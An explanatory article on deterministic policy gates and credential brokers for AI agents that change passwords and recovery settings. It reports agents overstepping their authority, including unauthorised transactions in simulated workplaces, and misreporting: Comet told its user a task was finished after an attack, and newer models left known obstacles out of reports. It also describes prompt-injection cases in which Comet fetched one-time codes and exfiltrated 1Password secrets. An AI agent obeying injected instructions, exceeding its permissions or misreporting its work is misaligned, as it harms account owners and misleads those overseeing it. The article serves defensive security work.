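# Fixed checks on AI agents that handle passwords and account changes

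## Passwords, account recovery and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Some agents can now sign in to websites, change passwords and process requests from people who have lost access to an account. The model may choose the wrong action, and anyone who can add text to its input may be able to steer it. Engineers can therefore place fixed checks between the model and the account. These checks are ordinary program code that allows or refuses each action by rules set beforehand.

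A customer of an online shop wants to replace her password because thieves have stolen the shop's customer passwords. She opens her password manager, a program that keeps her credentials in an encrypted store called a vault, which has its own password. (A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a one-time code, an access token, or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key used instead of a password.) She copies the old password into the shop's login form, and the shop's server sends her browser a session token. As long as that token is valid, she has a signed-in session, and the shop treats every request carrying the token as hers. She then enters a new password on the settings page and saves it in the vault. If she makes a mistake, she can click "forgot password", and the shop will send a link to her recovery address, the email address it has on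 record for her.

An agent does the same work through tool calls, which are structured requests to perform one action with stated arguments, such as opening a web address or filling a particular field with a particular value. The model writes a request, and the program around the model carries it out and returns the result, usually the text of a web page. The model then writes the next request. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. A password change needs both kinds. Apple has announced a version of this for its Passwords app that signs in and replaces weak or leaked passwords after a single tap, according to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords*.

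### What each action gives away

A mistake at some steps of this task would do much more damage than at others. The table lists six actions, roughly from least to most damaging.

| Action | What a wrong use gives away | The owner's way back |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a password into a login form | One signed-in session | End the session |
| Revealing the password | Use of the password from any device | Change the password |
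| Changing the password | The account, to whoever knows the new password | Reset it through the recovery address |
| Changing the recovery email | Every later password reset | Appeal to the site's support staff |
| Switching off two-factor authentication | The protection that remains when a password or mailbox falls into the wrong hands | Switch it on again, if still able to sign in |
| Changing the vault's own password | Every credential in the vault | Often none |

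Filling in a password is the least risky action only when the form is genuine. On a page that imitates the shop's, filling in the password reveals it to whoever runs the page.

Two-factor authentication means that a site requires a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone, as well as the password. Switching it off doesn't give anyone access by itself, but it removes an obstacle that someone with a stolen password or mailbox would still face. The owner may not notice, because signing in has become easier. The recovery email could arguably rank above it, especially on sites where the second factor is weak. The case is clearer for the vault's password, because many password managers derive the encryption key from it and keep no copy, so the company cannot let a locked-out owner back in.

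Apple's iPhone protections are stricter about changing the means of getting back into an account than about using a stored password, which is also the main division in the table. *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes extra requirements that apply when a phone is away from familiar places. Opening stored passwords takes a face or fingerprint scan, with no passcode as a substitute. Changing the Apple Account password takes a scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. Apple applies the same delay to adding or removing a trusted device, a Recovery Key or a Recovery Contact, so that the owner of a stolen phone has time to mark it as lost.

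### Why the recovery address controls the account

Password resets are for people who cannot prove their identity in the usual way. *Lost and Found* (Rao, 2025) defines a recovery method as an independent communication channel that the provider and the user have agreed on, and a recovery token as the one-time password or link that the provider sends through it. When someone enters a username and asks for a reset, the site sends a token to the address on record, and whoever presents that token can choose a new password. The site does not verify who read the message. It treats the reader as the owner because the message went to the owner's address, and if the address on record changes, it treats whoever reads messages at the new address as the owner.

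Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), write such dependencies as logic. Let X stand for access to the account, P for a valid password and E for access to emailed codes and links. The arrow ⇐ means "is implied by", so that whatever stands on its right is enough for whatever stands on its left. An ordinary site then has two rules:

- X ⇐ P (a valid password opens the account)
- P ⇐ E (access to the mailbox is enough to set a valid password)

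Together they give X ⇐ E, which means that anyone with access to the mailbox can get into the account without the old password. Between August and October 2024, Wang and colleagues went through the login and reset procedures of 50 major websites by hand. They found that 49 allowed access with a single factor, and at 44 of those 49 (89.8%) access to the mailbox was enough. Eight of the 44 accepted an emailed code at the login page, and the other 36 allowed access through a password reset.

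*Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this weakness. Email was enough to recover the password at 89.1% of 239 high-traffic sites. The studies used different samples, so the two percentages may match partly by luck, but neither gives any reason to think that sites have moved away from email.

A second factor adds little protection if it can also be used to reset the password. Let S stand for access to codes sent by text message or voice call. A site that requires both a password and such a code has the login rule X ⇐ P ∧ S, where ∧ means "and". If the site also lets people reset a password by text message, then P ⇐ S, and replacing P with S in the login rule leaves X ⇐ S, so access to the codes is enough to log in. Wang and colleagues found 33 sites that supported two-factor authentication, and 18 of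 them (54.5%) still allowed a password reset by email alone when it was switched on. Someone with access to the owner's email could then log in if the site also accepted an emailed code as the second factor, but not if it required a code from the owner's phone. Of the 33 sites, 12 accepted an emailed code alongside a password. The study left out risk-based checks, in which a site asks for more proof when a login looks unusual, so some of these routes may be harder to use in practice than the logic suggests.

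Changing the password does not undo a change to the recovery address either. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes a related flaw in which a site keeps a half-finished change of email address valid after the owner resets the password. Whoever began the change can complete it later, receive the next reset link and lock the owner out.

Access to email is therefore a high privilege for an agent, even if the agent can't open the password vault. An agent that can read its user's mailbox and fill in web forms effectively holds the credentials to most of that user's accounts.

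### Mistakes and prompt injection

An agent can damage an account even when no attacker is involved. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents that divide their work among several models, includes the instructions for an agent whose only job is to fill in credentials. They tell the agent never to generate random credentials when the credential store holds none. Inventing a password is an understandable error for a system that produces plausible text. A login form would reject the invented password, but a password-change form would accept it, and if the store had no copy, the owner would have to go through a reset. The instruction may make this error rarer, but it cannot by itself block a wrong tool call.

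Tests easily turn up failures by AI agents on ordinary tasks, so one should not count on an agent to do what the user asked just because nobody is interfering. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested a browser agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a set of everyday tasks without any attack. The agent completed 79.2% of them overall, including all of the account tasks but only half of those about order history. This figure is not an estimate of how often an agent would harm an account, because an unfinished task is usually just a nuisance and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

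Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. Brave's security team put instructions in a web page where a human visitor would not see them. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet went to the user's email and fetched one-time passwords. The model receives the user's request and the page as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority.

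Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text somewhere and waits for the agent to read it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes into the agent's own input, as a person talking to a support agent can. Kim and colleagues also list malicious data that contains no instruction, such as a payment detail that the attacker has supplied. Account recovery is exposed to this as well, because an attacker's email address is an ordinary value in the field for a new recovery address, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none.

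### Probabilistic models and deterministic checks

A language model produces its output piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. The program running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent's choice of action is therefore probabilistic, and the same request can lead to different tool calls at different times.

It is possible to remove the random draw and always take the most probable piece. Suppose that this made the output repeat exactly, which in practice it does not always do. The account would be no safer. Write the agent's proposed action as

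a = f(u, w)

where u is the user's request and w is the text that the agent has read on the web. Without randomness, f gives the same action whenever u and w are the same. But the attacker chooses part of w, and can try one wording after another until the action is the one he wants. Repeatability may even help him, since wording that works once will work again in the same circumstances.

A deterministic check is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict for the same action and recorded facts, without asking a language model. Its verdict has the form

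v = g(a, r)

where r stands for the recorded facts, such as which website a password belongs to or whether the owner has confirmed a new recovery address. The web text w does not appear. An attacker can still influence which action the agent proposes, but no text the model reads can change the verdict on that action. This is the useful property, and a model that merely repeats itself does not have it. The property also depends on where r comes from. If the code takes "the owner's address" from an email that the agent has just read, w has come back in by another door.

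A model-based check, by contrast, is a classifier or second language model that judges whether an action is safe. It can weigh circumstances that no rule covers, but it makes errors, and an attacker who can influence the text it reads can look for them. *Building Browser Agents* concludes that defences based on detecting attacks typically make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack. Malnick (2026) draws the same boundary in *How 1Password secures agent architectures*. Everything in the model's context counts as untrusted, and the deterministic program around the model handles secrets and decides which outbound requests to block. 1Password sells software for that outer layer and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

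### Older ideas from computer security

The problem of a program that nobody can fully trust, acting with somebody's authority, is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered what would happen if one of the legitimate users was malicious and could run any program he liked. Keeping intruders out would not help, since this user was already inside. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

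- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure was the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended this check when running most of its own code on the user's behalf. Anderson argued that the operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to analyse completely, so it could not itself serve as the monitor during those periods. A language model is even harder to analyse completely, because nobody can examine its behaviour on every possible input. A policy gate, which can be small even when the model is enormous, is a reference monitor for agents. Every tool call must pass through the gate, which uses deterministic checks to allow or refuse it.

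Anderson assumed that all users would be positively identified at all times, and left how to identify them outside the concept. That assumption fails in account recovery, where users cannot identify themselves in the usual way.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of these, least privilege, requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. An agent replacing one shop password doesn't need access to the whole vault or the mailbox. It may not need to see the password either, if it signs in through a credential broker, a program that uses a credential on the agent's behalf without revealing it to the model.

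Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent's signed-in session is one such remembered result. The site checks the password at login and may still rely on that check an hour later, when the agent asks to change the recovery email.

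Separation of privilege means that a mechanism with two keys is stronger than one with a single key, provided that different people or programs hold the keys. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Dual control applies the principle to account changes by requiring two separate parties to approve an action. The reset by text message violates the principle because one phone number supplies both keys.

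*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) may be the oldest description of what goes wrong in prompt injection. It describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

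Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the permission that came with the program, and had no way to keep them apart. A rule against writing to the billing file would not have been enough, because other files in the directory were sensitive too. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each name an object and grant access to it. A user could then give the compiler a ticket for his own output file but not for the billing file, because he would not have one.

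An agent signed in to someone's account is a deputy of the same sort. The owner's session supplies the authority, a web page supplies the new recovery address, and the site receives one request that doesn't distinguish the two sources. The agent is more exposed than the compiler, which took only a file name from its user, because a web page can also change what the agent tries to do. A check therefore has to establish who supplied the recovery address as well as whether the agent may change it. A provenance label, which records where a value came from and whether that source is trusted, can carry this information. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave what they describe as the first formal definition, for programs, of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity,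 which concerns keeping untrusted data from influencing what a system trusts.

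## Why a low failure rate does not limit the harm

An agent that resists 99 attacks out of 100 may still need fixed checks, even though they take work to build and sometimes refuse a proper request. The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of series of attempts, that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A low rate is worth having, but it is an average over a particular test and does not measure how many times an attacker can try or how much a single success would give him.

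### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to mislead an agent succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the chances of the others, the chance that two in a row fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n in a row fail is (1 − p)^n. Either they all fail or at least one succeeds, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

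If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299, which is not many if each attempt is only a message to a support agent.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts. If he plants text on a page that 10,000 agents visit, each signed in for a different user, and the attack works on 1% of them, about 100 attempts succeed. The risk to each user is small, but the attacker may not care whose account he gets.

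Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests how well AI models resist attacks. A single strong attack got through the defences of Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

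The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that an attack has a 2% chance per attempt against half of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has succeeded against 43% of them, compared with the formula's 63%. The share can never exceed 50%. More generally, the function (1 − p)^n is convex in p, so its average over a mixture of targets is at least as large as its value at the average p. For a given average, variation between targets can therefore only lower the share that eventually fall, although the easy targets are still more likely to fall than the average suggests.

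An attacker who learns from refusals pushes the result the other way. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. Then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and what he learns from each refusal raises the chance for the next attempt by 0.1 percentage points, he has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If he learned nothing, the chance would be 39%. The 0.1-point increase is an invented figure, but refusals often do contain something useful, such as which part of a request the agent objected to.

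If the agent is open to the public, an attacker can also test different wordings on his own account, then use only the one that worked against the victim's account. The service then records a single, successful attempt against the victim. A limit on attempts per account does little against this approach, though it still helps against repeated attempts on the victim's account.

### What a clean test record shows

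A developer might answer that its agent has never failed in testing. How much this is worth depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%, since with any higher rate a clean record would be more surprising still:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

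Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios when it acted as a browser agent. The Decoder took the figure from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. If each scenario counts as one random trial, the upper limit is 3/129, or 2.3%, so the true failure rate could still be one in fifty.

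Showing that an agent's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, one agent running nonstop would take nearly six years, although a developer can run many agents at once. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. The result would also apply only to the model tested. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so a developer using the newest model would have had to start counting again after eleven weeks.

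Even three million clean trials don't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses the input. Random trials estimate how often the agent goes wrong on ordinary pages, but an attacker needs only one wording that misleads it. Similarly, three million random combinations would almost certainly fail to open a ten-digit lock with an undocumented second code, but a burglar who had learnt that code would get in at once.

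In serious evaluations, testers act as attackers instead of sampling ordinary pages, so the result depends on how good the testers are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to each defence than the original tests had suggested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on very hard hacking exercises while two decoy services, which it was not authorized to attack, offered an easier way to score. Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority in real use, because the test covered only two decoys in one unusual kind of task.

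### Two checks that fail together

Another possible answer is to add a second model-based check. If each check misses 1% of harmful actions, both will miss the same action 0.01% of the time only if their misses are independent.

Let X be 1 when one check misses a harmful action and 0 when it catches it, and let Y be the same for the other check. Both have mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their correlation r measures how far the misses coincide, with 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same actions:

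r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

At p = 1% and r = 0.3, the probability that both checks miss an action is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or 0.31%, about thirty times the figure for independent checks. The second check misses 31% of the actions that the first one missed, so it removes roughly two thirds of the remaining failures instead of 99%.

Improving each check doesn't remove this problem. If each check's miss rate p falls to 0.1% and the correlation r between their misses stays at 0.3, both checks miss 0.03% of harmful actions, while independent checks would both miss 0.0001%. Almost all of the remaining joint misses come from the correlation, because p² shrinks so quickly.

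The value of r is probably above zero. Two language models may have learnt from much the same text, and if they come from one developer, they may have gone through the same safety training. They may also be reading the same page, where a sentence claiming that the owner has already confirmed a new address by phone could easily persuade both. A developer can use models from different companies, or show the second model only the proposed action and not the page. Either step may lower r, but the developer still won't know how high it is against an attacker looking for wording that passes both checks.

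A safeguard that stops most single attacks will stop a much smaller share of long series of attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of individual attacks succeeded. With improved safeguards, 1.4% did, a reduction of more than four fifths. For the later Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on a system with a graphical interface. It was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only about a quarter. These were different models in different tests, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts would produce this pattern.

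Deterministic checks can also fail together. Two rules that rely on the same customer record will both be wrong if someone has altered it. An engineer can find this dependency by reading the code, but has to run experiments to measure the correlation between two models' failures, and an attacker can change that correlation.

### Bounds and expected losses

A bound is the worst outcome among the actions a system permits, whatever the model proposes. Let A be the set of actions that the policy gate allows, given the recorded facts, and let L(a) be the harm that action a would do. The bound on one action is

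B = max L(a), taken over every a in A

The expected loss from one action is

E = Σ Pr(a) · L(a), summed over the same set

where Pr(a) is the probability that the model proposes a. The model's probabilities appear in E and are absent from B. Replacing the model with a better one lowers E but leaves B unchanged. To lower B, somebody has to take the worst actions out of A, for example by having the gate refuse every change of recovery address that the owner has not confirmed.

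B also applies to only one action at a time. If the gate allows the same harmful action on a million accounts, the bound for the whole service is a million times B, unless another rule limits the number of actions.

The example in this table is a service whose agent changes a million passwords a year. Every figure is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
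| Password changes in a year, one per account | 1,000,000 |
| Changes in ordinary use that cost the owner the account | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of each lost account | $500 |
| Chance in a year that an attacker finds wording that works on every agent it reaches | 1% |
| Accounts such wording reaches before staff notice | 50,000 |

In ordinary use the service loses ten accounts a year, which costs $5,000, or half a cent per change. Few managers would spend much to reduce that. The attack would cost 50,000 × $500, or $25 million. If it has a 1% chance of happening, it adds $250,000 to the expected loss, fifty times as much as all the ordinary failures. The measured failure rate of 1 in 100,000 does not include this risk, because it covers only ordinary use.

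The 1% chance is also the least reliable number in the table, because nobody can look it up. The expected loss is proportional to it, so if the chance is really 10%, the expected loss from the attack is $2.5 million. The upper bound on the loss does not depend on this chance. Nothing in the service stops the damage at 50,000 accounts, so the bound counts all one million accounts, for a loss of $500 million.

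Now suppose the owner must confirm each change from a device the agent cannot use, and the gate refuses further changes whenever 400 are waiting for confirmation. The ten ordinary losses still happen. But an attacker with perfect wording can now take at most 400 accounts, a loss of $200,000, before the gate closes and staff have to investigate the backlog and reopen the gate. The expected loss from the attack falls to at most $2,000, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

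At a million changes a year, or about 114 an hour, owners would have to confirm within three and a half hours on average to stay under the cap, and a few hundred owners who forgot to confirm could stop the service for everybody. A real service would need to clear old requests in a way that an attacker could not exploit. Whether the bound is worth this trouble depends on the harm, and for a lost account it usually is.

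### Results for browser and computer-use agents

The newest system cards show large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Opus 5 had already improved greatly on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic named injection resistance in coding, computer use and browser use as its largest gain in agent safety. However, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

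Gray Swan's figures allow a rough comparison between companies because they give the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports this kind of estimate for Astra on 1,810 curated attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks were meant to cause harm such as data theft and unauthorised payments. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe.

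| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

These sources may not all use the same set of attacks, so the order of the leading models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by different attacks. A company that runs an agent on a model at the bottom should assume that a persistent attacker will succeed.

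How a developer counts failures greatly affects how safe a model looks. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, counted per query, which is a failure rate of 0.21%, compared with 8.5% against Gray Swan's attacks. Repetition explains part of the gap, since at least one of 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder. They came from contests in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so contestants could not tune them to that model, and an attacker working on Astra today might do better.

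The risk also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards, while on the graphical system a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of its remaining vulnerability is in graphical computer use. Account work is exposed to this weakness because changing a password on a website usually means operating its pages, and a company may prefer a budget model for such a routine task.

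Browser agents have improved the most. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent before safeguards, and the rate for Opus 5 was zero in the 129 scenarios mentioned above. The drop is far too large to be luck, but the zero applies to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may account for some of the difference.

Developers have also become more open about how repeated attempts affect an attack's chance of success. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. It found that Anthropic showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. By September, OpenAI was reporting Astra's results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

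Agents also overstep without any injected text. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and always left a safe way to finish the task. Under its default instructions, which tell the model when to stop and ask the user, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without those instructions, the rates were 6.8% for Astra and 38.0% for Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show that models usually, but not always, follow an instruction to ask first.

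### Will better models be enough?

These improvements support a serious objection to building fixed checks at all. If models keep improving, a developer could wait for safer ones instead. The flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of queries in OpenAI's indirect injection test, and its successor, Astra, failed on 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction. Other risks are falling too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse, and Hong and colleagues found that an agent broke fewer rules when it ran on a stronger model.

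A low failure rate may be enough when mistakes can be fixed, as when an agent very occasionally fills in a password on the wrong page and the owner notices and changes it. It is less reassuring when a single successful attack can't be undone. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 19 attempts at Sol's rate and 330 at Astra's. A script could easily make 330 attempts, and an attacker who can rehearse on his own account could make them all there instead of against the victim.

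Progress is also uneven. OpenAI reported regressions in how well its GPT-6.2 models resist jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving forbidden help, and tightened the models' refusals in response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this along with OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but the omissions matter directly for account changes because an agent that leaves out an error message may let the owner believe that a failed password change went through.

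Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI expected some attacks on AI browsers to persist. Opus 5's perfect score makes that expectation look more pessimistic but does not refute it, because 129 scenarios cannot rule out a failure rate of one or two per cent or an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Better models send fewer bad proposals to a gate, so it interrupts people less often, but that is a poor reason to leave the gate out.

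### Mistakes by human staff

Impostors have long talked customer support staff into handing over accounts, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from an agent that fails no more often than the person it replaces. Comparing their failure rates is a reasonable way to judge expected loss, because customers are better off on average if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff did and the mistakes are equally serious.

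Two systems with the same average failure rate can carry very different risks. Suppose impostors make 10,000 account recovery requests, and staff and AI agents would each wrongly grant an average of 1% of them, or 100 accounts. If staff decide each request independently, the number of lost accounts will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose the agents all run the same model, and the 1% is the chance that an attacker finds wording that works on all of them. Then there is a 99% chance that no account is lost and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

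Real cases lie between these extremes. Employees often follow the same script, and a caller who knows its questions can prepare the answers. Agents may see different records and respond differently to the same message. But copies of one model are more alike than employees are, and an attacker can practise on a copy for as long as he likes, whereas an employee may remember his voice or mention the strange call to a colleague.

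Human slowness also limits the damage, though nobody designed it as a security measure. An employee who needs ten minutes for each request can give away at most six accounts an hour, however gullible he is. An agent that replaces him and handles thousands of requests at once has no such limit, even if it is more careful with each request, so the service has to set one deliberately.

Human error is a better reason to check both people and agents than to exempt agents. A check that blocks reset links to unconfirmed addresses works the same way whether a person or a model requests the link.

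## Letting an agent sign in without showing it the password

In March 2026, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* showed how much an agent can reach when its user's password manager is open in the same browser. The browser was Perplexity's Comet, and the password manager was 1Password, which runs as a browser extension. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 to make signing in to websites smoother while Comet worked for users.

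The attack did not require a stolen password or a flaw in the code. Signing in to 1Password on a new device takes both the account password and a Secret Key, a long code that the user's device generates. But once the user has unlocked the browser extension, the browser can open the web version of the vault without either. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. Comet acted inside that browser, so while the extension was unlocked, it had the same authority over the vault as its user.

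The attacker sent a calendar invitation that contained instructions, and the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting. In the first version of the attack, Comet opened the web vault, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker's server by loading an ordinary web address. In the second, Comet went to the vault's account settings, set a new password the attacker had chosen, and sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key, which gave the attacker everything needed to sign in on a new device. Comet told the user that the calendar task was finished.

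The agent signed in to the vault, revealed the password, changed the account password and sent the secrets out, and nobody asked the user to confirm any of these steps. 1Password's settings page required the current password before accepting a new one, which helps protect against a stranger at an unlocked computer. But the extension filled in the current password for the agent, so the check showed only that the extension was unlocked. Two-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in with the new password, but it would not have protected the entries that Comet could already read.

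Zenity Labs reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that it was not a vulnerability in its product. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) state the company's position that nothing had broken the encryption or bypassed a control, and that the agent could do only what a signed-in user could do. They add that the extension fills a login only on a matching website, and only one item at a time. These limits did not protect the vault account, because the attack took place on 1Password's genuine website and someone who controls the account does not need to extract its items one by one.

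This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with every component working as designed. Automatic sign-in even met the principle 1Password published when it launched in Comet, that authorization must be deterministic. But the rule depended on whether the extension was unlocked, which doesn't show who is making the request.

By mid-February 2026, both companies had made changes.

| Company | Change | Must the user switch it on? |
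|---|---|---|
| 1Password | A setting that stops automatic sign-in to the web vault | Yes |
| 1Password | A confirmation before the extension fills a login | Yes |
| Perplexity | Better detection of injected instructions | No |
| Perplexity | Stricter demands for confirmation before sensitive actions | No |
| Perplexity | A list of websites on which the agent may not act | Yes |

According to Zenity Labs, the two 1Password settings together would have prevented the attack, and so would adding 1Password to Perplexity's list of blocked sites. These are the deterministic protections, and users have to find them and turn them on. The changes that apply to all users seem to depend on software recognising an attack or a sensitive action, which it will sometimes fail to do.

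### How a credential broker works

Comet could open the vault itself. A credential broker removes that access and tells the model only whether the sign-in worked. 1Password released a broker for Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. The steps below come from 1Password's security description and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, so the security claims are the companies' own.

1. **Pairing.** Before the first use, 1Password's desktop app checks, through the operating system, that the program asking to connect carries a valid signature from Anthropic. The user then confirms the connection.
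2. **Session.** Each new agent session receives its own cryptographic keys, and every request must prove possession of them. A login approved for one session is invisible to the others.
3. **Request.** When Claude reaches a login page, it asks for a login for that site and may attach a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to look for matching items.
4. **Approval.** The desktop app shows the user which login Claude wants. The user can approve it, choose a different one or refuse, and confirms with a biometric check such as a fingerprint.
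5. **Filling.** The desktop app sends the login, encrypted, to the browser extension, which fills it only into a page that matches the website saved with it. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills the form, submits it and verifies that the submission went through.
6. **Result.** Claude learns that the sign-in succeeded or failed. After a failure, the extension clears the form before Claude looks at the page again.

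The approval step needs a trusted prompt, which is an approval window that the agent cannot alter or answer. A dialog inside a web page would not qualify, because an agent that can click a link can click "Allow". 1Password's prompt belongs to a separate program and asks for a fingerprint, which an agent cannot supply. The agent still writes the reason for the request that the user sees in the prompt. 1Password displays that reason as plain text so that it cannot imitate the prompt's controls. A misled agent could still give a false reason that sounds true, so the name of the login is a better thing for the user to check.

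The pause during filling matters because a password in a form is part of the page, so an agent reading the page at that moment could take the password into its context. Software around the model has to enforce the pause, since a model following an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to stop reading the page.

Claude can see the result and the title, username and website of each item the user has approved, but it never receives the password or the one-time code. If that holds, no later prompt injection can make Claude repeat them, however easily Claude is misled. This is the kind of bound described in the previous section.

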